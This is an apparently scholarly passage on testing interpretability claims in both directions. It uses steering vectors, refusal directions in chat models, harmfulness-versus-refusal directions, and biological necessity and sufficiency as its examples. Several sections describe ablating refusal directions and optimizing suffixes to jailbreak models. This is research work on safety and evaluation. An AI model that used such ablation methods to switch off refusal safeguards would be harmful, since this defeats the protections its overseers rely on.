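where LN is the normalization and W turns the final vector into a score for each token. The prompt does not appear in either expression. A model steered this hard gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and doubling the strength changes nothing.

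The two directions may saturate at different strengths. With a typical form of normalization, the two sets of limiting logits are exact opposites, but their most likely tokens may not have opposite meanings. A vector for joy may make "happiness" the top token at one extreme and a punctuation mark at the other. The researchers found that punctuation sometimes dominated the output at certain strengths, interrupting the otherwise smooth rise of the concept.

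A single token's probability can be misleading even before saturation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, most tokens become more likely up to some steering strength and then less likely, while the probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising. This happens because the few tokens that the vector favors most gain probability at the expense of the rest. A researcher who scores refusal by the probability of one opening word could therefore see the score fall under a strong positive push even as refusals become more common.

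Researchers need to test several strengths in each direction to detect saturation. If small pushes change the log-odds by the same amount in both directions, but one side flattens first as strength increases, the gap between the two results comes from the chosen strength. If the slopes already differ near zero strength, the difference must have another cause. Another sign of saturation is that replies to unrelated prompts start to look alike.

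### Concepts without a single opposite

Subtracting a vector for calm may make a model's output sound anxious, angry or merely less calm, because a concept, unlike a vector, doesn't always have exactly one opposite. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gives "speaks like a pirate" as an example of a concept with only one pole. Sentiment has two poles, positive and negative, and a difference-in-means vector for it worked about as well in reverse. Its win ratio was 0.64 on positive prompts, and the reversed vector's was 0.72 on negative ones.

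*The Assistant Axis* (2026) steers chat models away from their usual assistant persona, a direction with no clear opposite pole. Slight steering made the models more willing to adopt other roles, and stronger steering produced a mystical or theatrical voice. The result also varied by model, and Gemma 2 27B tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Steering reliably removed the assistant persona, but a scoring rule that counted only one particular opposite persona would have shown a weak effect.

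Labels that sound like opposites can also be misleading. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reverses the activity of labeled neurons in a model that generates proteins. This fully inverted the effect of ordinary steering on a measure of how strongly a protein repels water. But reversing the "low weight" neurons and reversing the "high weight" neurons both increased the proteins' molecular weight.

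Good and bad news may not be true opposites inside a model. When Venkatesh patched activations from emotional prompts into neutral ones, good news typically had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the model, and bad news 14% to 27% of the way through. A separate bad-news direction had a strong effect in Llama but only a weak one in the Qwen models. So subtracting the good-news direction at its own layer may not activate whatever the model uses for bad news.

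A researcher can test for this cause by computing a second vector from examples of the supposed opposite, then comparing the effect of adding it with the effect of subtracting the first vector. If the two interventions produce different behavior, the concepts do not lie on one line. A judge who does not know which opposite the researcher expects can also help by describing the negatively steered replies.

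Researchers can avoid some of the problem when they build the vector. *From Stories to Features* (2026) pairs each concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious, and uses two stories with the same setting, characters and plot. A calm vector computed against the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, would largely measure pleasant against unpleasant. Naming the opposite makes the negative direction easier to interpret, but the researcher still has to check that steering in that direction moves the model toward the opposite.

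### Which scale to report and which prompts to use

Someone deciding whether to use a steered model needs percentages to know how often it will misbehave, but the change in log-odds is the better measure for comparing the two directions. A paper should therefore report the baseline rate, the rate after each push, and both changes in log-odds with their uncertainty.

Log-odds are unreliable when the counts are very small, and infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add half a reply to each count. With 100 replies, zero refusals then gives log-odds of −5.3 and one refusal gives −4.2, so a single reply shifts the result by 1.1. When the next token clearly marks the behavior, using the model's own probabilities avoids this problem. These probabilities can also reveal changes that sampling would miss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept can become several times more likely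 and still be too rare to show up in the sampled text.

The best test prompts are ones on which the model shows the behavior about half the time. An average of 50% over the whole set is not enough. Suppose the model refuses half of the prompts 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time. Adding 2 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt raises the average from 50% to only 53%. If every prompt had started at 50%, the same shift would raise the average to 88%. Researchers should sample several unsteered replies per prompt and choose prompts with intermediate rates. They then need a fresh unsteered run for the baseline, because some of the chosen prompts will have shown intermediate rates by chance.

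Many behaviors have few such prompts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits by how strongly the unsteered model already expresses them before judging whether steering can amplify them. The same sorting would show which traits suit an induction test and which a suppression test. Adding examples to the prompt, as Bigelow and colleagues did, can also move the baseline, provided the steered and unsteered runs use the same examples.

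If the researcher needs two sets of prompts, their baselines should mirror each other around 50%, for instance 10% for induction and 90% for suppression. A shift of +2 in log-odds raises the first to 45%, and a shift of −2 lowers the second to 55%. Both are changes of 35 points, so a difference between the two directions on such prompts does not come from the percentage scale.

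## What passing in both directions leaves undecided

The refusal direction passes the bidirectional test in many chat models, yet researchers still disagree about what it is. Other directions may also pass, and a direction that passes may represent a related concept instead of the intended one. The score may treat replies as the same when they differ in important ways. Even a real effect may come from a general-purpose part of the model, or occur on only some of the prompts.

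### Several directions that pass

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions other than the difference in means. They started from a random vector and used gradient descent to train it toward three goals:

- With the vector ablated, the model should answer harmful requests.
- With the vector added at one layer, the model should refuse harmless requests.
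- With the vector ablated, the model's replies to harmless requests should stay the same.

The first two goals are the two halves of the bidirectional test. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the trained directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and adding them induced refusal more reliably. The trained directions also did less damage. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 56.7 with the trained direction ablated and 52.8 with the difference in means ablated.

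The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero (and at least one above it)

where the b's are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers trained the b's so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, then ablated 256 directions drawn at random from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions.

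A cone could still reflect a single refusal direction. Suppose later layers read only one direction, t, and b₁ and b₂ each lie at 45 degrees to it. Ablating either one halves the signal along t. If half the signal is too little to cause refusal, every direction in the cone passes the suppression test. With five vectors equally close to t, ablating one removes only a fifth of the signal, which would explain why the weakest directions fail first in larger cones.

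### Representational independence

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers compute new values from whatever an ablation leaves behind. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore define a stricter condition. Directions u and w are representationally independent if, at every layer ℓ,

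cos(h(ℓ), u) = cos(h(ℓ) after ablating w, u)

and the same holds with u and w exchanged. In other words, ablating one direction leaves the other as strongly present as before.

The researchers trained a series of directions, each meant to be independent of the difference in means and of all the earlier ones. Ablating these directions one at a time produced far more jailbreaks than ablating random vectors, though later directions worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, the jailbreak success rate rose as they ablated more directions together, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

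This is good evidence that the original direction is not the only one that controls refusal. It is weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Take a made-up model that refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates, a and b, is above 10:

| Request | a | b | Sum | Sum with a ablated | Sum with b ablated | Sum with 8 added to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
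| Harmful | 8 | 5 | 13 (refuses) | 5 (answers) | 8 (answers) | 21 (refuses) |
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 5 (answers) | 5 (answers) | 0 (answers) | 13 (refuses) |

Coordinate b passes both tests, and ablating either coordinate leaves the other unchanged. But b is 5 on every request, so it carries no information about which requests to refuse. Changing b has the same effect as moving the threshold.

Patching *b* between runs on different requests (an interchange intervention) changes nothing, as with the constant coordinate in the earlier steering example. Copying *a* from the run on the harmless request into the run on the harmful one makes the model answer.

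Wollschläger and colleagues checked whether prompts can influence their first independent direction. They searched for suffixes that would make the model comply and also reduce the direction's presence in its activations. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Prompts can therefore reduce the direction's presence, but the jailbreaks may have had another cause, because the search also rewarded compliance directly. The experiment also does not show that ordinary harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction.

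### Eleven ways to induce a refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. They chose a set of harmless prompts of which Gemma 2 9B refused half, and adding any one of the directions raised refusal to at least 93%.

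Ablating the eleven directions had much less effect. Eight removed fewer than 2% of the model's refusals of prompts it should refuse, and the best removed 14%. The effect evidently depends heavily on the choice of examples. A direction from a filtered selection of prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset removed 76% of refusals, while the standard direction from the same dataset removed 1.8%. The weak results therefore do not show that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

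There is also a general reason why adding a vector cannot single out one direction, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain. For small pushes, steering changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the later layers respond. If J turns some vector v₀ into zero, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. Ablation can tell the two apart. Suppose v and v₀ have equal length and lie at right angles, and the model's activations contain none of v₀. Ablating v + v₀ then removes only half as much of v as ablating v itself.

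The experiments of Venkatesh and Kurapath support a more limited claim. Adding random vectors at right angles to v barely changed scores for traits such as politeness. But in Qwen2.5 3B, the extra vector changed the logits about as much as the steering did (for politeness, the distances were 53.0 and 53.1). Steering with v alone and steering with the extra vector added had similar effects on the trait score but different effects on the model's output.

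No finite search can prove that a direction is unique, but researchers can train alternatives, check them for independence and ablate them together. Until they do, "a direction that controls refusal" is a safer description than "the refusal direction".

### Harmfulness or refusal

The two groups of requests used to compute the refusal direction differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. The direction might therefore represent a request's harmfulness or the model's tendency to refuse it.

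To separate these, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) also used harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. Activations clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model went on to refuse, and by refusal at the last template token before the reply. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

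Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary induction test could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion task", which asks the model whether a request could cause harm. It should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

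| Request | Unsteered answer | Answer after steering along harmfulness | Answer after adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb to "No" and did not change the answer about the cake. If the direction represented harm, the answer about the cake should have changed to "Certainly" and the one about the bomb should have stayed the same.

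The task does not settle what the refusal direction represents. In a comment on a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. Asking for the answer as "A" or "B" would help distinguish the two possibilities, because a direction for negative words should not favor either letter, while a direction for declining should make the model give neither.

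An interchange intervention could also test the harmfulness direction without involving refusal. The researcher would take a harmful request and a harmless request that the model accepts, and copy the coordinate along that direction from the harmful request into the harmless one. The model's answer about harm should then change.

The distinction can help detect jailbreaks, because some suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector using Qwen2's harmfulness signal recognized 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, recognized 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make models harder to jailbreak.

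Changing the question can correct other interpretations too. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model along a "pain" vector while it chose between buttons. When the buttons promised relief, the model chose the harmful one 44% of the time, about twice as often as under a typical random direction. But it named the harmful button whichever question it was asked, so the paper does not interpret these choices as a preference for harm.

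### Refusals that turn into deflections

A yes-or-no score can hide a change in what the model does. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of prompt that Gemma 2 9B refuses: harmful requests and questions about itself (such as what its system prompt is). For each kind, they found the 250 SAE features at layer 20 whose activity rose most relative to their activity on ordinary questions.

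Both sets of features pass a bidirectional test, though they induce few refusals. Setting the harm features to their usual level for harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, and doing the same with the self-reference features made it refuse 7. Random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts.

For suppression, the researchers ablated each set and scored the replies in two ways. One score searched for typical refusal phrases. For the other, a language model sorted replies into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or the framing without openly refusing) and neither. These are the results for 20 questions about the model itself:

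| | Before ablation | After ablating the self-reference features |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase search:** refused | 100% | 35% |
| **Language model:** formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| **Language model:** deflection | 35% | 50% |
| **Language model:** neither | 0% | 10% |

The phrase search showed that the model stopped refusing 13 of the 20 questions, but the language model that scored the answers classified 18 of them as refusals or deflections. A third score, which rated compliance from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55). The ablation mainly changed how the model avoided the questions.

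The phrase search counted every deflection as a refusal before the ablation, but it must have missed most of them afterward, presumably because the wording had changed.

This happened less with harmful requests. Ablating the harm features at layer 20 reduced formal refusals from 20 to 14 out of 20. Deflections accounted for only one of the six lost refusals, and compliance rose by a clear 0.85. At layer 31, deflections accounted for three of the five lost refusals. The samples are small, so these counts give only a rough idea of how often the problem occurs.

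The yes-or-no score can also stay nearly the same while the replies change. Khindkar and Povarova added a direction for harmful content while the model read ten questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its use of words and phrases about safety and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions gave at most 2.2. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it could not give information that might be used to harm others.

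Joad and colleagues found similar differences when they steered Gemma on harmful requests. The model cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal when they used a direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics in every refusal when they used one derived from inappropriate topics. A yes-or-no refusal score would not distinguish between these replies.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each kind of reply separately, along with how much of the requested information the replies contain. They also need a clear rule for borderline cases. Three of the researchers working with Joad labeled 450 replies as refusals or not and disagreed on about 11%, typically replies that asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

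### Bottlenecks

The residual stream at the last token after the last layer passes a bidirectional patching test for every behavior, because the logits depend only on this vector. Copying it from a refused request into a harmless one makes the model begin a refusal, and copying it the other way makes the model begin an answer. The same patch would work for arithmetic or for choosing a name. The vector contains the results of these computations, but the computations themselves happen earlier in the model.

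This case is easy to recognize, but a bottleneck in the middle of a model could be mistaken for a mechanism. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an undated guide to evaluating interpretability claims, compares such a bottleneck to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line is not part of any manufacturing process.

The guide recommends ablating each circuit on every task, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did. Neuropsychologists call the two-by-two version a double dissociation if each ablation mainly harms its own task. The phrase-search results of Khindkar and Povarova have this form:

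| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

The table suggests that neither set is a bottleneck for refusal in general. But the 35% comes from the same phrase search that missed the deflections. On the compliance score, only the harm features had a clear effect on their own kind of prompt, so half of the double dissociation is uncertain.

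A component can also be specific to a behavior but only pass along a signal from elsewhere. Researchers can test for this with interchange interventions on the component's inputs. Suppose a component is claimed to combine two facts: that a request is harmful and that it is not for a work of fiction. Patching either fact alone should change the component's output as the claim predicts. If the output instead follows one earlier signal that already combines both facts, the component only relays that signal.

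*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a further test in which the researcher trains the behavior away and checks whether the component changes. Zhao and colleagues report that models' internal judgment of harmfulness largely survived fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful requests. This suggests that the judgment is an input to refusal and not part of refusal itself. The test can miss a real mechanism, though, because fine-tuning may bypass a component and leave it unchanged.

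### Averages over different kinds of prompt

An average effect can hide differences between prompts, as it did for the steering vectors that backfired on some inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the IOI task overall. It turned out to be involved in only one of the two name orders, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and not when Mary came first.

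In a larger example, Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction, derived from safety refusals, on prompts that Gemma 2 9B had refused, with 47 prompts in each of eleven categories. The model still refused about 19% on average, but the rate was about 5% in the seven categories concerned with safety and content policy and 42% in the other four, which include incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot perform. A claim based on the average would overstate how well the direction explains refusals in those four.

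A direction can pass the two halves of a bidirectional test on different kinds of prompt. Suppose there are 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and half of each set is about chemistry. Adding the direction makes the model refuse all the harmless chemistry requests but no other harmless ones. Ablating it makes the model answer all the harmful requests that are not about chemistry but no other harmful ones. Refusal rises from 0% to 50% on the harmless requests and falls from 100% to 50% on the harmful ones, but the two interventions never work on the same topic.

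Researchers can detect this by reporting the result for each prompt and breaking both halves down by the same categories. The post on population statistics recommends reporting the variance alongside the average and measuring how much of that variance a suspected factor, such as name order, explains. It also warns against searching through many factors, or removing prompts until the results look consistent, since either can produce a pattern by chance. Researchers should choose the categories in advance and confirm any pattern they find on new prompts.

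## Should interpretability require both directions?

Testing both directions leaves much undecided, but it may still be worth requiring if papers that report only one direction contain more mistakes. Biologists have tested both directions for decades, and much of their debate about what the results mean also applies to neural networks.

### Loss and gain of function in biology

In a loss-of-function experiment, geneticists disable a gene and see whether some process, such as cell division, still happens. In a gain-of-function experiment, they make the gene more active, or active where it is normally silent, and see whether the process happens too much or in the wrong place. According to *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019), geneticists have summarized such results with the words "necessary" and "sufficient" for about 70 years. Neuroscientists adopted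 the words when they learned to switch neurons on and off, for example with optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light.

Anderson and Sternberg defend these experiments by describing what researchers did without them. Researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that oscillated with the time of day but were only outputs of the clock. Then Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes, which are central to it. A probe on a language model can mislead in the same way, by finding something that accompanies the behavior without causing it.

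Gain-of-function tests help distinguish components that control a behavior from those that are merely required for it. Removing a car's fuel or its accelerator pedal stops it from running. Pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster, but adding fuel to a half-full tank does not. Biologists call a gene "permissive" if it works like the fuel and "instructive" if it works like the pedal. The attention heads and MLPs that every task's circuit shared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* may well be permissive, but ablation alone cannot show whether they are.

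In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver built a related idea into his definition of a mechanism. On his account, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behavior if changing the part changes the behavior and changing the behavior changes the part. Researchers can test the first condition by interfering with the part or stimulating it, and the second by bringing about the behavior by ordinary means and watching what the part does.

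A bidirectional test involves interfering with a component and stimulating it, but not recording its activity while the model runs normally. In the invented model that refuses when *a* + *b* exceeds 10, coordinate *b* passes both halves of the test even though it is 5 on every request. Recording *b* on harmful and harmless requests would show that it is the same for both. Craver's account also requires this kind of recording, which takes very little work in a network.

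Philosophers have criticized the mutual manipulability account because a behavior of the whole system consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behavior separately from the parts. Baumgartner and Casini call this criticism decisive in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) offered a revised version of the account in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Şerban (2026) argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the revision reduces being part of a mechanism to causal mediation. If so, the revised account describes the same quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure when they noise and denoise attention heads.

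### What biologists dispute

In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) call biologists' use of the phrase a logical fallacy. Experiments on a gene cannot show that it is necessary and sufficient in the strict logical sense, since other genes might have the same effect. The Yoshiharas suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would prefer that biologists state the limits of each experiment. Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for two results, not as a definition.

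For interpretability, the wording matters less than the risk that a strict standard will exclude real causes. Neuroscientists once applied such a standard to "command neurons", single cells thought to set off a whole behavior. According to Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, the Yoshiharas count only three that meet the strict criteria: one in the lobster, one in the sea slug *Aplysia* and one in the fruit fly. They think the misapplied logic did harm, in part by discrediting other potentially important neurons.

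Anderson and Sternberg concede that the phrase is more ambiguous when an experiment covers a group of neurons, because some members may produce the gain-of-function result and others the loss-of-function result. This can happen even with two neurons. In fruit flies, two interneurons control feeding, and activating one may be enough to start it, while stopping it may require silencing both. The same ambiguity applies to the sets of 250 SAE features that Khindkar and Povarova used, because the features that induced refusals when raised need not be the ones that mattered when ablated. Anderson and Sternberg would say that the group has both effects "as a population".

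Gomez-Marin (2017) makes a more basic objection in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*. If a neuroscientist activates a circuit and a cat chases a mouse, the experiment shows that the intervention was enough to cause the chase in that setting, but not how the cat normally comes to chase mice. Tests of sufficiency and necessity can also both give false positives and false negatives, because interventions have side effects and the brain compensates for them.

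Grace Lindsay makes a similar point in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay for The Transmitter. Activating one brain area causes a behavior only if downstream areas are in a suitable state, which experimenters usually cannot measure, so a slightly different experiment may lead to the opposite conclusion. Lindsay still considers such experiments useful, and wants researchers to study the conditions under which an effect occurs.

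Neural networks remove part of this difficulty, because a researcher can record every activation downstream of an intervention, change some of them and run the same prompt again. Gomez-Marin's complaint is harder to answer, since a component can pass tests in both directions while nobody knows what it computes.

### An argument for requiring both tests

A case for making both tests a requirement in interpretability could run as follows:

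1. If a component is the mechanism for a behavior, activating it will produce the behavior and removing it will stop the behavior.
2. Each test has false positives that the other can catch.
3. In a neural network, the second test is cheap once a researcher has run the first.
4. Therefore, anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should report both tests.

The opening premise is too strong for individual components. Anderson and Sternberg describe some genes that are necessary for a process but can't start it alone, and others that can start it but have substitutes. The equivalents in a network are inputs to AND gates and OR gates, respectively.

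A failed suppression test can also lead researchers to miss an important effect. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Researchers had argued in several studies that memory retrieval does not require it. Anyone who planned experiments around those studies might never have discovered that activity there can be sufficient for retrieval.

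Researchers usually answer the objection from redundancy by testing the whole group of substitutes together. If the group contains everything that can produce the behavior on the tested prompts, removing it has to stop the behavior. But the researcher must first find the group, which the co-ablation method of Gong and colleagues did well for the name movers in GPT-2 small and much less precisely elsewhere. When suppression fails, it can remain unclear whether the component has undiscovered substitutes or the model never used it. Requiring papers to pass both tests would therefore reject some real mechanisms, a problem that requiring them only to report both would avoid.

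### How much the second test adds

Both kinds of false positive occur in practice, and in two studies the other test exposed them. Birardi and Paulo's random features often removed a model's old answer but almost never produced the intended new one. Sutter and colleagues could control a model's addition through a supposed "carry" variable that the model barely depended on.

How often this happens depends on whether the two tests tend to fail together. Take 1,000 candidate components, of which 100 are real mechanisms. Suppose a real mechanism passes each test 80% of the time, independently, and any other candidate passes each test 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much is at stake:

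| Evidence required | Real mechanisms that pass | Other candidates that pass | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction only | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both, with independent errors | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both, where half of the false positives on induction also pass suppression | 64 | 45 | 59% |

A mechanism that has passed the induction test is about as likely to be real as not. Passing the second test as well is fairly strong evidence that it is real if the two tests' errors are independent, but adds only a little if the errors are correlated. In both cases, requiring both passes also rejects 16 real mechanisms that had passed the induction test.

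Errors will be correlated when the two tests share a flaw. Adding a vector and subtracting it are tests at the same layer, usually with the same scoring rule. In the earlier example with two coordinates, patching along the diagonal raised the refusal score through a dormant pathway, and ablating the diagonal lowered it through the same pathway. A grader that mistakes one kind of reply for another can also distort both results.

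Researchers can reduce the problem by changing more than the sign in the second test. For instance, they could follow steering with a patch of the whole activation, which uses only values the model produces on real prompts. They could also score one test by token probabilities and the other by the full text of the replies.

An experiment on rats shows why the method matters as well as the direction. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes rats that had learned to press a lever. Briefly silencing part of their motor cortex with the drug muscimol impaired their performance, and so did using light to make neurons there fire. Permanent damage to the same area did not, and the researchers concluded that the drug had shut down other circuits too. Exciting the area and briefly silencing it had the same effect, much as pushes in opposite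 directions both raised the average wager in Walsh and Barkett's experiment.

Anderson and Sternberg interpret such discrepancies differently. An animal takes days or weeks to recover from surgery, which gives the rest of the brain time to compensate, so an area may have had a role even if permanently damaging it has no effect. The researchers who studied the rats doubted that a brain could switch circuits without practice. This dispute would be easier to settle in a network, because the weights do not change during an ablation. Any compensation has to happen within the same run, where a researcher can observe it.

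### What the second test costs

Testing the second direction usually takes little computation. Reversing a steering experiment may take one changed line of code, whereas a biologist may need different animals and equipment. Most of the effort goes into finding prompts where the behavior is present and others where it is absent, then running controls and checking text quality for each set.

Some behaviors, such as malicious advice from a well-trained chat model, occur too rarely for researchers to test whether an intervention suppresses them. Researchers can try to elicit the behavior by fine-tuning a second model or adding examples to the prompt. If neither works, they can report the induction test, explain why there is no suppression test, and limit their claim to what the induction test supports.

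The opposite problem arises with behaviors that are nearly always present, such as writing grammatical sentences. An induction test then needs inputs or activations that the researcher has deliberately corrupted. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, part of an unsigned online framework that also includes *The Neuroscience Lens*, accepts two methods. One ablates everything outside the proposed circuit. The other restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run and computes

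recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. The page cites recoveries of 87% for the IOI circuit, 89.5% for a circuit that compares numbers and 93% for one that handles subject–verb agreement, all in GPT-2 small. For circuits, then, the induction half is already familiar work.

### Passing a bar and reporting a result

Even if both tests are informative and practical to run, requiring them could change how researchers search for components. Arditi and colleagues chose each refusal vector from a pool of candidates partly by how well it did on both tests. If reviewers demanded success in both directions, more researchers would search until they found a component that happened to succeed.

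The Mechanistic Validity criterion sets a threshold of 70% recovery, which researchers should state in advance. Doing so prevents them from lowering it after seeing the result, but they could still try many circuits until one passes. A better safeguard is to select candidates with one test and reserve the other for evaluation, as the preview of the refusal study did. Researchers should also report how many candidates they tried and repeat both tests on new prompts.

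*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related danger, that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. It calls for minimal guidelines that the community can revise, and a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results. The motivating example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right and showed that they could not be compared because their methods differed, a problem that a fixed pass mark would not have uncovered.

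The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement. A paper that claims to have found *the* mechanism for a behavior should report an induction test and a suppression test of the same component, with baselines and controls for each, whether or not both succeed. If one test is impossible, the paper should say why. Requiring results rather than success allows for redundant causes and removes much of the incentive to search for a component that passes both tests. The requirement doesn't apply to a paper that claims only that a vector can make a model refuse.

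### How often claims exceed the evidence

A requirement would matter most if researchers often claimed more than their experiments showed. Joshi and colleagues looked into this with a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated each claim for the strength of its method and the strength of its wording on the same scale of three steps:

- **Association:** a probe can support this, and "predicts" or "correlates with" expresses it.
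- **Effect of an intervention:** ablation, patching or steering can support this, and "mediates" or "causally affects" expresses it.
- **Counterfactual:** this concerns what would have happened on a particular input, or whether a mechanism is unique. "Encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as wording of this strength.

The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the 185 scorable claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Lack of space in abstracts does not explain this, since the rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%). The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, averaging 64% per paper.

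The figure depends heavily on the rater. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main ratings with human oversight. When seven models rated the same claims from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. The coding rules are also debatable, because they place "encodes" on the highest step, while the survey's own checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the survey measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

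Running tests in both directions would hardly change this number. The survey puts both ablation and steering on the middle step, so a claim about "the refusal mechanism" would still count as overstated even if the paper used both. Joshi and colleagues recommend both noising and denoising as a partial remedy, but authors would also have to adjust their wording.

### Asking for assumptions instead

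Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose instead that interpretability papers state their identification assumptions, as economists routinely do. These are the conditions that must hold for a result to support one causal explanation over its rivals. They say a paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. It should also list the assumptions in a numbered section, explain how each could be tested or what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if they failed.

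Lin and Liu audited two samples of papers. For the first, one person read 10 well-known papers and found no section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some assumptions. In eight of the 10, a measure such as the effect of an ablation fully or partly replaced a statement of assumptions. For the second, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They also found no such section, but an abstract would rarely mention one even if the paper had it. The sample of 10 is therefore stronger evidence, though Lin and Liu chose it deliberately and do not treat it as representative.

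Their slogan is that "validation is not identification", and it applies to bidirectional tests as well. A second direction is one more measurement until the author explains which assumption it tests. For the refusal vector, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Setting the coordinate to zero gives a value typical of harmless requests | Compare with the corrected ablation of Marshall and colleagues |
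| Adding the vector causes refusal by the same route as a harmful request | Patch the whole activation and compare the effects |
| Stock phrases measure refusal | Have a separate model sort the replies |

None of these tests is the other half of a bidirectional test, so disclosure and bidirectional testing are complementary, and a paper could meet either requirement without the other. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the section with boilerplate. They propose that reviewers look for real assumptions and real ways those assumptions could fail, which requires reviewers with time and expertise.

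The Mechanistic Validity framework comes closest to directly requiring both directions. It holds that any mechanistic claim needs evidence of sufficiency, lists "Showing necessity only" as the common failure, and tells authors who skip the sufficiency test to mark it as open. It goes too far in inferring that a component that restores the behavior must be doing the relevant computation directly. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring the last neuron brings back the answer even though an earlier head did part of the computation.

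Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* proposes a more careful approach, a grid with interventions as rows and types of claim as columns. It marks the cells where the intervention cannot support the claim even in principle. Ablation, for example, can show that a behavior depends on a component but not what the component represents. Filling in the grid would show that an induction test and a suppression test occupy two cells and leave others empty.

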